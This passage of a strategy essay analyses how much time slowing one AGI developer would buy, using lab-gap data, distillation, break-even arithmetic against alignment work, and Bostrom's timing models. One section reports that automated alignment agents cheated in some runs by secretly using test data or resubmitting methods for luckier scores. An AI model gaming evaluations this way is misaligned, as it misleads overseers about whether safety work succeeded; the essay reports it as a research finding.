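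Supporters of slowing a single project think there may be only a few groups near the front, and they note that AI researchers have sometimes missed simple but important ideas for decades, such as choosing sensible starting values for a network before training it. If AGI depends on an idea like that, one group might find it many years before another would. Persuading that group to slow down could then gain years, and a couple of years each from two groups might add up to enough time for real progress on alignment.

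The model's weak point is its assumption that the projects are independent. In the example with five projects and a rate of 0.1, the second project arrives an average of two and a half years after the first. For that gap to average three months, *r* would have to be 1, and then the first project would probably arrive within a few months. The model therefore can't describe a world in which AGI is years away but the leading developers are only months apart.

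That world is quite possible, because all the projects depend on some of the same unknowns, such as how much computing power AGI requires. If it requires more than people expect, every project will take longer, but they may still finish close together. So even great uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is no reason to expect long gaps between projects. A reason to expect them would be that one project could have something the others lack, such as a crucial idea or far more chips.

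### Copying and substitution

Both calculations also assume that rivals continue at their usual speed while one project stops, but copying would slow them down and substitution would speed them up.

In this version of the invented case, A is stopped for its first 12 months. B and C work at some fraction of their usual speed during that year, then return to normal.

| Rivals' speed during the stop | A | B | C | First arrival | Time gained |
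|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (they only copy A) | 36 | 39 | 45 | 36 | 12 months |
| 50% | 36 | 33 | 39 | 33 | 9 months |
| 75% | 36 | 30 | 36 | 30 | 6 months |
| 100% (independent) | 36 | 27 | 33 | 27 | 3 months |
| 125% | 36 | 24 | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| 150% | 36 | 21 | 27 | 21 | −3 months |

If A's rivals can only copy it, stopping A for a year delays everyone by a year. If A has a three-month lead and its rivals speed up by a quarter during the stop, there is no gain. If they speed up by more than that, the first arrival comes earlier than it would have without the stop. For a stop of length *d* and a lead of *G*, the gain is the smaller of *d* and *G* + (1 − *k*)*d*, where *k* is the rivals' speed as a fraction of normal.

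The longer A stops, the smaller the speed-up B needs to cancel out the time gained. If A stopped for two years, a 12.5 percent speed-up, sustained the whole time, would be enough for B to arrive in month 24.

A may also make up some of its lost time after the pause by drawing on an overhang of unused chips, data and ideas. If it recovered half of its delay, it would arrive in month 30. If the rivals only copy A, the gain would then shrink from 12 months to six. If they work independently, the gain would still be three months, because B would still arrive before A.

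The result therefore depends mostly on the gap and on how fast the rivals move during the stop. Researchers have measured the gap fairly well, at least for released models.

### How far apart are the leading developers?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Developers rarely test their models on exactly the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index therefore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. It simultaneously estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability.

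GPT-5's score is fixed at 150 to anchor the scale. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress. Epoch's scores and release dates also show when each company caught up with GPT-5, with scores rounded to the nearest point.

| Company | First model at GPT-5's level | Release | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
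| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 6.4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 9.4 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | July 2026 | 11.2 |
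| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash | July 2026 | 11.8 |

This example repeats the invented case with real dates. It assumes that GPT-5's level of capability was the dangerous one and that each company would have reached it on the same date whatever the others did. Stopping OpenAI for a year just before it released GPT-5 would have gained 3.4 months. Stopping Google DeepMind as well would have gained only six more days, because Anthropic was next. Stopping all three would have gained 6.4 months, and stopping xAI too would have gained eight. Ten companies reached the level within a year, so stopping nine of them would still have gained less than 12 months.

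GPT-5 was not unusual. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set 13 successive records on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. In Epoch's data, another company matched 12 of them, after waits that ranged from 16 days to seven months, with a median of about three and a half months. These figures are at the low end of Yudkowsky's range of three months to two years, which he gave in the chat MIRI published.

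Longer leads are possible. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay at the top is about seven weeks. That median understates how long a company can stay ahead of its rivals, because it is for individual models and companies often overtake their own.

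All these gaps are rough estimates. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for the score of Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the usual rate. Small differences in score can also mean large differences in time. OpenAI's o3 kept its lead over other companies for seven months by the central estimates, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it in less than three.

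Which company is ahead also depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone who wants to slow the leader therefore has to decide which abilities would make a system dangerous. If the main danger comes from AI that can write and improve AI software, the leader in mathematics may be the wrong company to slow.

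The leading developers have since moved closer together on the index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place, and that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. In late November, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) listed Anthropic and OpenAI as tied at 174.

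Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a one in three chance of being first, and another company would follow three and a half months later. These numbers are made-up guesses. If the rivals' speed didn't change, stopping one of the three for a year would gain about five weeks on average. This estimate treats all three as equally dangerous, although some developers are more careful than others.

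The companies' unreleased models could change this estimate a lot. A company might build a dangerous system and use it internally for months before selling it, and a company whose public models only match its rivals' might be far ahead in private. Release dates also reflect decisions about safety testing, prices and publicity. Estimating which company would get there first requires knowing when each one has the capability, which outsiders mostly don't know.

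### How far behind are open-weight models?

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that anyone can download and run them. The lag between these open-weight models and the best closed ones indicates how soon a capability spreads beyond the leading companies. It also roughly indicates how much time someone could gain by stopping all the leading closed developers at once.

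For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high to the public release of the open model's weights. He used scores from the Progress Index, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company's *AI Trends* describes the index as another estimate based on item response theory.

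| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights became public |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The leading open-weight model falls another day behind the frontier every day until somebody releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the current leader, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. By coincidence, Dborin's *Prediction* had named 3 December as the day an open model would reach the frontier.

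Other measurements of overall ability are similar. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, or eight ECI points, between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months using data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Whether the lag is shrinking or growing depends on the starting point. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used an index from Artificial Analysis and found a lag of nearly ten months in December 2024, which later fell to between two and three and a half months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

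The lag is longer in some areas that matter for safety. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

General scores may also understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models on a public benchmark's questions, or similar ones, so the private results are probably a better guide to ability on unfamiliar work.

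Developers can also choose which results to publicise. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published 35 benchmark results. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. But it scored 157 on Epoch's index, almost four points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

These lags suggest that stopping every leading closed developer would gain three to ten months before open-weight developers caught up. This estimate assumes that open-weight developers could maintain their pace without the closed models, which is doubtful.

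### How much do followers depend on the leader?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined whether developers with much less computing power can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Developers with less computing power can find better methods of their own, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

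AI methods spread to other developers within months. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Knowing that something is possible can be enough to make rivals seriously pursue it.

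OpenAI's o1 is the best recent example of how delaying a leader could delay everyone. Since the first reasoning models appeared, Epoch's frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six points a year for models that don't reason. Stopping OpenAI in 2024 would have postponed much of this progress across the industry if rivals started on reasoning models only because OpenAI had shown that they worked, but little of it if rivals were already working on the same idea. We can't tell which is true from the dates alone.

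Reproducing a method still takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader continued to improve. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy their rivals' findings.

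Training on another model's outputs, often called distillation, is a more direct way to copy. When developers trained smaller models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the results depended heavily on size:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Copy based on Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
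| Copy based on Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Copy based on Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Developers can distil a model like this, by training another model on its outputs, with about 4 billion tokens (the fragments of words that language models process). Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens that way. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can give a developer the results of several times as much computing power, though probably not ten times as much. Distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, and teaching a model to reason across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale trial-and-error training as well.

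Epoch's analysis suggests that without a leader, the followers would slow down but still make substantial progress. They have their own researchers and run their own experiments, but they make part of their progress with less work by drawing on what others have done. Copying a leader's outputs and methods mainly helps them catch up, so if the leader stopped, they could continue at full speed until they reached its level. After that, they would have to find the next steps themselves.

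If Anthropic stopped, a developer that trains on Claude's outputs could switch to GPT's or Gemini's. Stopping one company can therefore delay its imitators by a full year only if no other company is close behind, as was roughly true for OpenAI in the year after GPT-4. When two or three companies are almost level, the others can supply nearly everything imitators would lose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have huge computing budgets and strong research teams, so if one stopped, the other two would more plausibly keep working at nearly their usual speed than come to a halt.

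There is much less evidence on substitution. Researchers move between companies, and the richest developers can pay the most to attract them. AI developers spend most of their computing power on experiments, so a rival that acquired more chips could use them to run more. But a company that slows down may keep its staff and chips. If it moves the staff to safety work and uses the chips to serve customers, its rivals gain little, though they could gain a lot if it loses investors or closes.

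Even then, extra chips may produce only a modest speed-up. Suppose for illustration that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. A rival would then need about 56 percent more computing power to work 25 percent faster, the speed-up that let B cancel the whole gain in the invented case. If speed grew in direct proportion to computing power, the rival would need only 25 percent more.

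Estimating the time gained in a real case would require each developer's internal test results and training dates, since public releases show only part of the gap between developers. It would also require knowing how much followers slow down when they lose a project to copy. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing a competitor's progress before and after a leading company withholds a model or blocks the competitor's access. To measure substitution, they would have to track where the slowed company's staff, chip orders and customers went and estimate how much faster the recipients worked as a result. A real slowdown offers the most direct test, although it can be hard to tell what rivals would have done without it.

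### When AI does the research

All these measurements come from a period when people did most AI research. Epoch AI expects that leading companies will increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research, and that this could widen the gap even if their advantage in chips stays the same. In April 2026 this effect was perhaps noticeable but not decisive.

There are signs that it is growing. A study listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed a very demanding piece of code on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, proposed using scores like the index's to detect a rapid acceleration caused by automated research. The website Globaia, which uses the same method, puts the frontier at 174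 in November 2026, about 11 points above Epoch's figure for June. The frontier rose nearly twice as fast over those months as it had before, though this is a single jump and the pace may not last.

Faster progress doesn't automatically lengthen the gap in months. In the invented case, suppose that A's models become good enough to take over its research in month 12, when A has 12 months of ordinary work left. B reaches the same stage in month 15. If automation makes research four times faster, A finishes in month 15. B's date depends on what it has to work with:

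| B's situation | B arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same speed-up as A, from month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |
| Fewer chips, so research is only twice as fast | Month 21 | 6 months |
| Access to A's model from month 12, with the full speed-up | Month 15.75 | About 3 weeks |

If A and B have equal resources, the gap is still three months, but A can do a year's worth of ordinary work in that time. If B has fewer chips, it falls further behind, so slowing A could buy more time. If A sells access to the model that does its research, B gets nearly the same help and almost catches up.

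Epoch's researchers have argued that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up, coordinating and combining their work. If so, more chips would help the leader less than its rivals fear, and the gaps might stay about as long as they are now.

A company that stopped training new models but kept selling access to its best one would slow its own progress while still helping its rivals do research. Withholding that model would slow the rivals too, unless another company offered one as good.

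## Is the time gained worth more than the alignment work given up for it?

Slowing one project will probably gain weeks or months rather than years. Someone who spends a year trying to slow it might have spent that year on alignment, so the time gained has to be worth more than the lost work. For an average alignment researcher, even a short delay would make up for that loss.

### The 2022 proposal

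Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez had been encouraging nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. In November 2022, they argued in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* that many of those people should try to delay AGI instead. They thought about 20 percent of alignment researchers were already doing so and wanted 40 to 60 percent. Among people who recruit and organise for the field, they wanted the share to rise from about 10 percent to between 20 and 40 percent.

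Most of what they had in mind was persuasion. Researchers could discuss the dangers with staff at AI companies, turn abstract arguments into experiments, or build tests that reveal dangerous behaviour early enough for a company to stop. These efforts mostly target several companies at once, but the reasoning applies to a single company too. They gave four reasons:

- A one-year delay gives every alignment researcher an extra year, not only the person who caused it.
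- Some delays come just before AGI, when researchers know more and have better tools.
- Many people are better suited to buying time than to inventing new approaches to alignment. The best alignment researchers may be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so a median researcher may do more good by gaining time for the best.
- The work has side benefits, such as more trust between companies and more willingness to pay for safety.

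Larsen and his co-authors assumed that AGI was five to fifteen years away and that the alignment methods of the day would probably fail.

### The break-even point

A reader called Emrik, commenting on the copy that Akash Wasil posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed the first reason as a calculation. Total alignment work is the number of researchers times the work each does per year times the years available, so raising any of the three by 1 percent raises the total by 1 percent.

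There were then about 300 alignment researchers. If they were all equally productive, the field would lose 1/300 of a year's work when one of them left for a year. Delaying first arrival by 1/300 of a year, or about 1.2 days, would make up for that loss.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical group had been growing by 21 percent a year. The count comes from team pages and published research, and a commenter suspected that the true number was 50 to 100 percent higher because earlier counts had needed large upward revisions.

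| Alignment researchers | Where the number comes from | Delay that makes up for one lost person-year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2022 estimate | 1.2 days |
| 600 | 2025 estimate | 15 hours |
| 730 | 2025 estimate plus a year's growth | 12 hours |
| 1,200 | 2025 estimate, doubled for undercounting | 7 hours |

On the made-up odds used earlier, stopping one of the three leading developers for a year would gain only about five weeks, but that is worth nearly 60 person-years to a field of 600 researchers. Six researchers who spent a year on a campaign to stop that developer would break even if they had about a 10 percent chance of success.

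Emrik wrote that no sentence had ever changed their mind as quickly as the one about giving the whole field an extra year, but later added that they had become much less optimistic.

### A hundred researchers to persuade

Another commenter, Linch, intuitively agreed with the post but had a second intuition that seemed to conflict with it. Perhaps 30,000 people were trying to make AI more capable, 100 times as many as were working on alignment, so buying time ought to be 100 times less efficient on average than alignment work. Emrik replied that the number of capability researchers cancels out, since it makes both alignment and delay harder.

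Both calculations are right, and they give the same break-even point. If progress depends on the number of people working on it, delaying AGI by 1/300 of a year means removing 1/300 of a year's capability research, which is 100 person-years if there are 30,000 researchers. Someone who leaves alignment for a year would therefore have to prevent 100 person-years of capability research to justify it.

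The ratio has probably worsened. A commenter on the 2025 count thought the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If so, Linch's 30,000 would have grown to roughly 65,000 to 80,000 by 2025, or 110 to 140 per alignment researcher.

Too many researchers would have to quit for anyone to persuade them one at a time, so anyone who wants to slow AI development has to reach someone on Irving's short list, or that person's funders or regulators. This favours a campaign aimed at one project over general outreach, although the other projects will keep going.

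Linch also pointed out that capability researchers have no reason to resist alignment work. If someone invented a cheap alignment method that developers could install like any other software package, the big companies would use it and might be grateful. Asking companies and researchers to delay AGI, by contrast, threatens their profits and careers. Emrik answered that a larger industry also contains more people who might be persuaded by a good argument. That helps if persuading a few people is enough, but not if people who remain unpersuaded can replace them.

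Clumsy attempts to buy time can also do harm. Max Clarke, another commenter, said that someone who fails at alignment research affects the world about as much as someone who builds websites, but someone who fails at buying time may make AI researchers less willing to cooperate later. He had seen contempt online for anyone who seemed to be slowing the field down. Jan Kulveit thought that people the post could easily persuade to switch were probably a poor fit for such high-stakes work, and he feared an influx of people who understood neither the technical problem nor the strategy.

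Suppose an attempt has a 10 percent chance of gaining ten days. Its average gain is one day, well above the 15-hour threshold. But if it also has a 5 percent chance of backfiring and bringing AGI ten days closer, the average gain falls to 12 hours, and the researcher should have stayed in alignment. These numbers are invented, but they show how a low threshold can make a campaign look safer than it is.

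Alignment research can backfire too. The commenter RobertM argued that work intended for alignment had often advanced capabilities, and gave OpenAI as an example. Larsen and his co-authors agreed that many of their proposals carried serious risks and would work only if executed extremely well.

Yudkowsky had raised a similar worry in the chat that MIRI published, when a participant suggested stirring up public fear. He expected opportunistic officials to use that fear as a reason for their own country to build AGI first. The participant pointed out that public opposition had probably slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that it had also ruled out any good uses and driven the science into other countries.

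### Who should switch?

The break-even figures are for an average researcher, but few researchers are close to average in a field where a few are exceptionally productive. If ten of 300 researchers are each 50 times as productive as each of the other 290, the 300 together do as much as 790 ordinary researchers. To break even on a year away from alignment work, an ordinary researcher must delay AGI by only 11 hours, while one of the ten must delay it by 23 days.

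Larsen and his co-authors wanted anyone who might be exceptional at alignment work to keep doing it, and thought that six to twelve months of trying was often enough to find out. Emrik objected that buying time may depend even more than alignment work on a few exceptional people, because social influence tends to concentrate in those who already have it. In that case, most people who switched to buying time would achieve little, even if the average result was good.

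The value of switching also changes as more people do it. If *N* equally productive researchers have *T* years left, and *B* of them spend the whole period buying time and gain *b* years each, the total alignment work is

(*N* − *B*) × (*T* + *bB*).

The first person to switch breaks even when *b* is about *T*/*N*. The total is highest when the fraction who switch is

1/2 − *T*/(2*bN*).

If each person who switches from alignment work to buying time gains twice the break-even amount, a quarter of the field should switch. For 40 percent to switch, each has to gain five times the break-even amount. No more than half should ever switch, however much time each person gains, because only those who stay can use it. The upper end of the 2022 proposal therefore makes sense only if the people who stay are more productive than those who leave, or if each extra researcher adds less than the one before.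 Larsen and his co-authors believed the first, and the second is also plausible.

Slowing a project can also suit some people even if it ranks low for a typical person. A competition lawyer who tries to delay a merger between AI companies gives up no alignment research, so the 15-hour threshold doesn't apply. The lawyer should still ask whether the same effort would do more for a joint slowdown.

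Another alternative is to recruit more alignment researchers. One reader of the 2022 post noted that doubling the field would be relatively easy because it was so small, whereas buying time means getting many people to stop doing something they have an incentive to do. The field did double between 2022 and 2025. If people and years are interchangeable, doubling the number of researchers five years before AGI is as good as a five-year delay, which is far more than anyone could gain by slowing a single project.

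Extra time and alignment work may not be interchangeable. *A note about differential technological development* gives an example in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can run side by side but take 25 years each, because every step depends on the one before. Researchers would have enough time if AGI were 26 years away, but if it arrived two years sooner, they would fail however many of them there were.

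The numbers are deliberately simple, and 25 years is longer than most people in the field now expect to have, but the same reasoning applies to shorter periods. If the last step of a safety test takes six months regardless of how many people work on it, and AGI is five months away, a one-month delay would help more than a thousand recruits.

### What is the delay for?

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months or two years would be for "if we all die at the end". He thought that alignment would require a breakthrough, and that even then the remaining work would take some minimum amount of time. A delay shorter than that would only postpone the disaster.

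The value of a three-month delay depends on how much more time alignment needs than developers are on course to allow. If it needs exactly two more years, three months would not help. If it is equally likely to need any amount from zero to ten more years, there is a 2.5 percent chance that three months would be enough, so the delay adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success. The table gives other invented cases.

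| Extra time that alignment needs | Gain from a three-month delay | Gain from a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 years | 0 | 100 points |
| Anywhere from 0 to 2 years | 12.5 points | 100 points |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10 years | 2.5 points | 20 points |
| Anywhere from 0 to 50 years | 0.5 points | 4 points |
| 50% chance that no amount is enough, otherwise 0 to 10 years | 1.25 points | 10 points |

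A short delay is worth more when the shortfall in time for alignment is uncertain than when it is known to be large. Nobody knows how long alignment will take, so the first row doesn't describe anyone's real situation well. Even someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would have to be very sure of a large shortfall to think three more months were worth nothing.

Even if alignment were known to need two more years, a three-month delay could still help, because eight separate delays of that length add up to two years. The first seven would achieve nothing by themselves, but the eighth would fail without them. Someone who can cause only one of the eight therefore has to guess how many of the others will happen.

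After the 2021 chat, Rob Bensinger of MIRI reported Yudkowsky's estimate of the extra time alignment takes. A responsible project that hurries where it can, but is careful enough to have more than a 25 percent chance of success, would take 50 percent or two years longer than a reckless one, whichever is less. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives this as a minimum. Yudkowsky's reasons for the extra time were that alignment requires more code and testing, and prevents developers from doing everything the fastest way.

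By one estimate, a careful project takes nine months if a reckless one would take six, and two extra years if the reckless one would take four years or more. Leading developers have recently been about three and a half months apart, typically, so a careful leader could finish before an equally capable but reckless rival only if the reckless route took seven months or less. Delaying the rival by another three months would raise that limit to 13 months. The delay would therefore change who finishes first only if the reckless route took between seven and 13 months, and the careful leader might still have nearly a 75 percent chance of failing.

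### Are late months worth more than early ones?

A reader of the 2022 post asked what it could mean for extra time to come "later", since any delay to AGI moves the date. The difference is what AI can do during the extra time. Slowing down years before AGI gives researchers longer with weak AI, whereas stopping just before building a dangerous system gives them the same amount of extra time with AI that is nearly as capable as AGI.

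Larsen and his co-authors called the second kind "end time". Both kinds let the field grow and give it more years for work that can't be done in parallel. Only end time lets researchers study a system close to the one they need to align and use it to help with their research. Larsen and his co-authors thought a year of research with powerful AI assistants might be worth five to ten ordinary years.

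Suppose AGI is five years away, and AI assistants will triple the value of alignment research in the last year. Without a delay, the field does the equivalent of 4 + 3 = 7 ordinary years of work. A one-year delay now raises that to eight, while a one-year delay at the end raises it to ten. A commenter added that slowing down now can even reduce the time available at the end, if careful companies use up their lead before it would be most useful.

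*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence on how much AI can help with alignment work. The study covered ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and obeying harmful requests. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt got about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the results, and the agents could build on one another's work for up to 48 hours.

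The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving new agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

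The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, who couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead is luck. But agents can make that many attempts cheaply. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the training chips, while they paid the researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

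All ten problems had tests that show whether a method works, which alignment as a whole lacks. Even so, 2.4 percent of the agents' 1,601 runs involved cheating, such as secretly using the test data or resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded these runs, but cheating is harder to catch when nobody knows what the right answer looks like.

AI is much less impressive at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose between pairs of safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human expert and 50 percent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points, so it may have been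 barely better than guessing. Baig and colleagues argue that automating safety research requires models to do well at hard-to-verify tasks like this one.

The alignment research that AI can't speed up will limit how much faster the whole field can go. If AI makes the measurable half of the work ten times faster but doesn't speed up the hard-to-check half, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times faster. With the same tenfold gain elsewhere, the hard-to-check work could be no more than about 11 percent of the total for research to go five times faster, the low end of the 2022 estimate.

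AI assistance could also make researchers wrongly confident. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how AI agents could, even without sabotaging the research, produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The developers would then believe they had aligned the next system when they hadn't. A month gained late would be worse than useless if it persuaded a company to launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

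Months gained late therefore look more valuable for problems where progress is easy to measure, and possibly less valuable for the hard-to-check problems that most worry pessimists. Saving a limited delay for later makes the most sense for those who expect AI to do most of the research, and less sense for those who think the hardest part will still depend on a few people thinking for a long time.

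### What does delay cost people alive today?

Delay has another downside besides the lost alignment work. If AGI went well, it might cure diseases and slow ageing, and people who die during a delay would miss that. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide when to have risky surgery. Waiting may make AGI safer, as it may make the surgery safer, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime.

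A three-month delay would lead to about 15 million more deaths if a successful AGI could have prevented all deaths in that time. If the delay also reduced the chance of human extinction by 2.5 percentage points, it would save an average of about 200 million of the roughly 8.2 billion people now alive. The delay breaks even if it reduces that chance by about 0.2 points. Three months would therefore be worthwhile in most of the uncertain cases above, but in the case with a known two-year shortfall, it would lead to the 15 million deaths without any benefit.

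Bostrom begins with a starker choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it, and that successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

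Few people who want to slow one project want to prevent AGI forever, so his models of timing are more relevant. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than the product of the share of people who would die that year and the chance that AGI would have gone well.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years of life implies that 2.5 percent of people die each year. In this simplified version of his model, the best delay is about nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 20 percent. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. If the death rate stayed at that level, the best delay would be nearly 20 years. The death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so the best delay is somewhere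 between these two figures.

The best length of wait also depends on other assumptions. It is longer for people who care less about the distant future, because the extra centuries are worth less to them, and shorter if life after AGI would be much better than life now. Old, sick and very poor people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so Bostrom thinks giving their interests extra weight favours launching sooner.

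His models also favour late delays. He assumes that safety research advances moderately before AGI, extremely fast for weeks or months once researchers have the real system to study, and fairly fast for about a year after that, then slows down. The best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Sometimes it is even best to speed up development before AGI. If he is right, defunding a project that is years away from AGI wastes time, while persuading the same project to wait before launching a finished system could be very valuable.

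This conclusion depends on the burst of progress at the end, which Bostrom assumes but doesn't demonstrate. It also depends on a developer keeping a finished AGI under control while rivals catch up. He doesn't claim that his models settle what anyone should do, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it would help.

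In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that he found the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He was 58 and worried that AI would kill him before he turned 65.

Bostrom's calculations also count only people who are already alive. He also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but he set that aside and says in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he might never finish it. In 2003 he showed that if future generations count too, even a very long delay to new technology can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. On that view, a three-month delay could be worth its 15 million deaths even if it reduced the chance of extinction by far less than 0.2 percentage points.

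## Which project would it help to slow, and when does slowing one add risk?

Slowing a careful developer can let a careless one finish first, and the extra time for alignment may not make up for that.

### A careful leader and a careless follower

Suppose there are only two projects. A is careful and could build a dangerously capable system in month 24, while B is careless and would build one in month 27. If both finished in month 24, A's system would have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and B's a 50 percent chance. Every month after that gives alignment researchers more time and lowers both risks by one percentage point. These numbers are invented.

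A could finish in month 24, or it could use its three-month lead for safety work and still finish just ahead of B.

| What happens | First to arrive | Month | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finishes as soon as it can | A | 24 | 30% |
| A uses up its lead | A | 27 | 27% |
| Someone delays A by 12 months | B | 27 | 47% |
| Someone delays B by 12 months, and A uses up its lead | A | 39 | 15% |

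Delaying A gained three months and delaying B gained nothing, counting only when the first project finishes. But delaying A for a year is the worst option in the table, because B would then finish first, and three months of extra safety work don't make up for B's carelessness. Delaying B is the best option, as long as A spends the extra year on safety.

Delaying A by three months or less would do no harm, because A would still arrive first. If its staff worked on safety in the meantime, the delay would only force A to do what a careful leader would do anyway. A longer delay would do harm because it would exceed A's lead.

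The same comparison works for other numbers. Let *a* and *b* be the risks from the leader and the follower, *G* the leader's lead in months, and *s* the percentage points of risk that a month of safety work removes.

- A leader that rushes leaves a risk of *a*.
- A leader that uses up its lead leaves *a* − *sG*.
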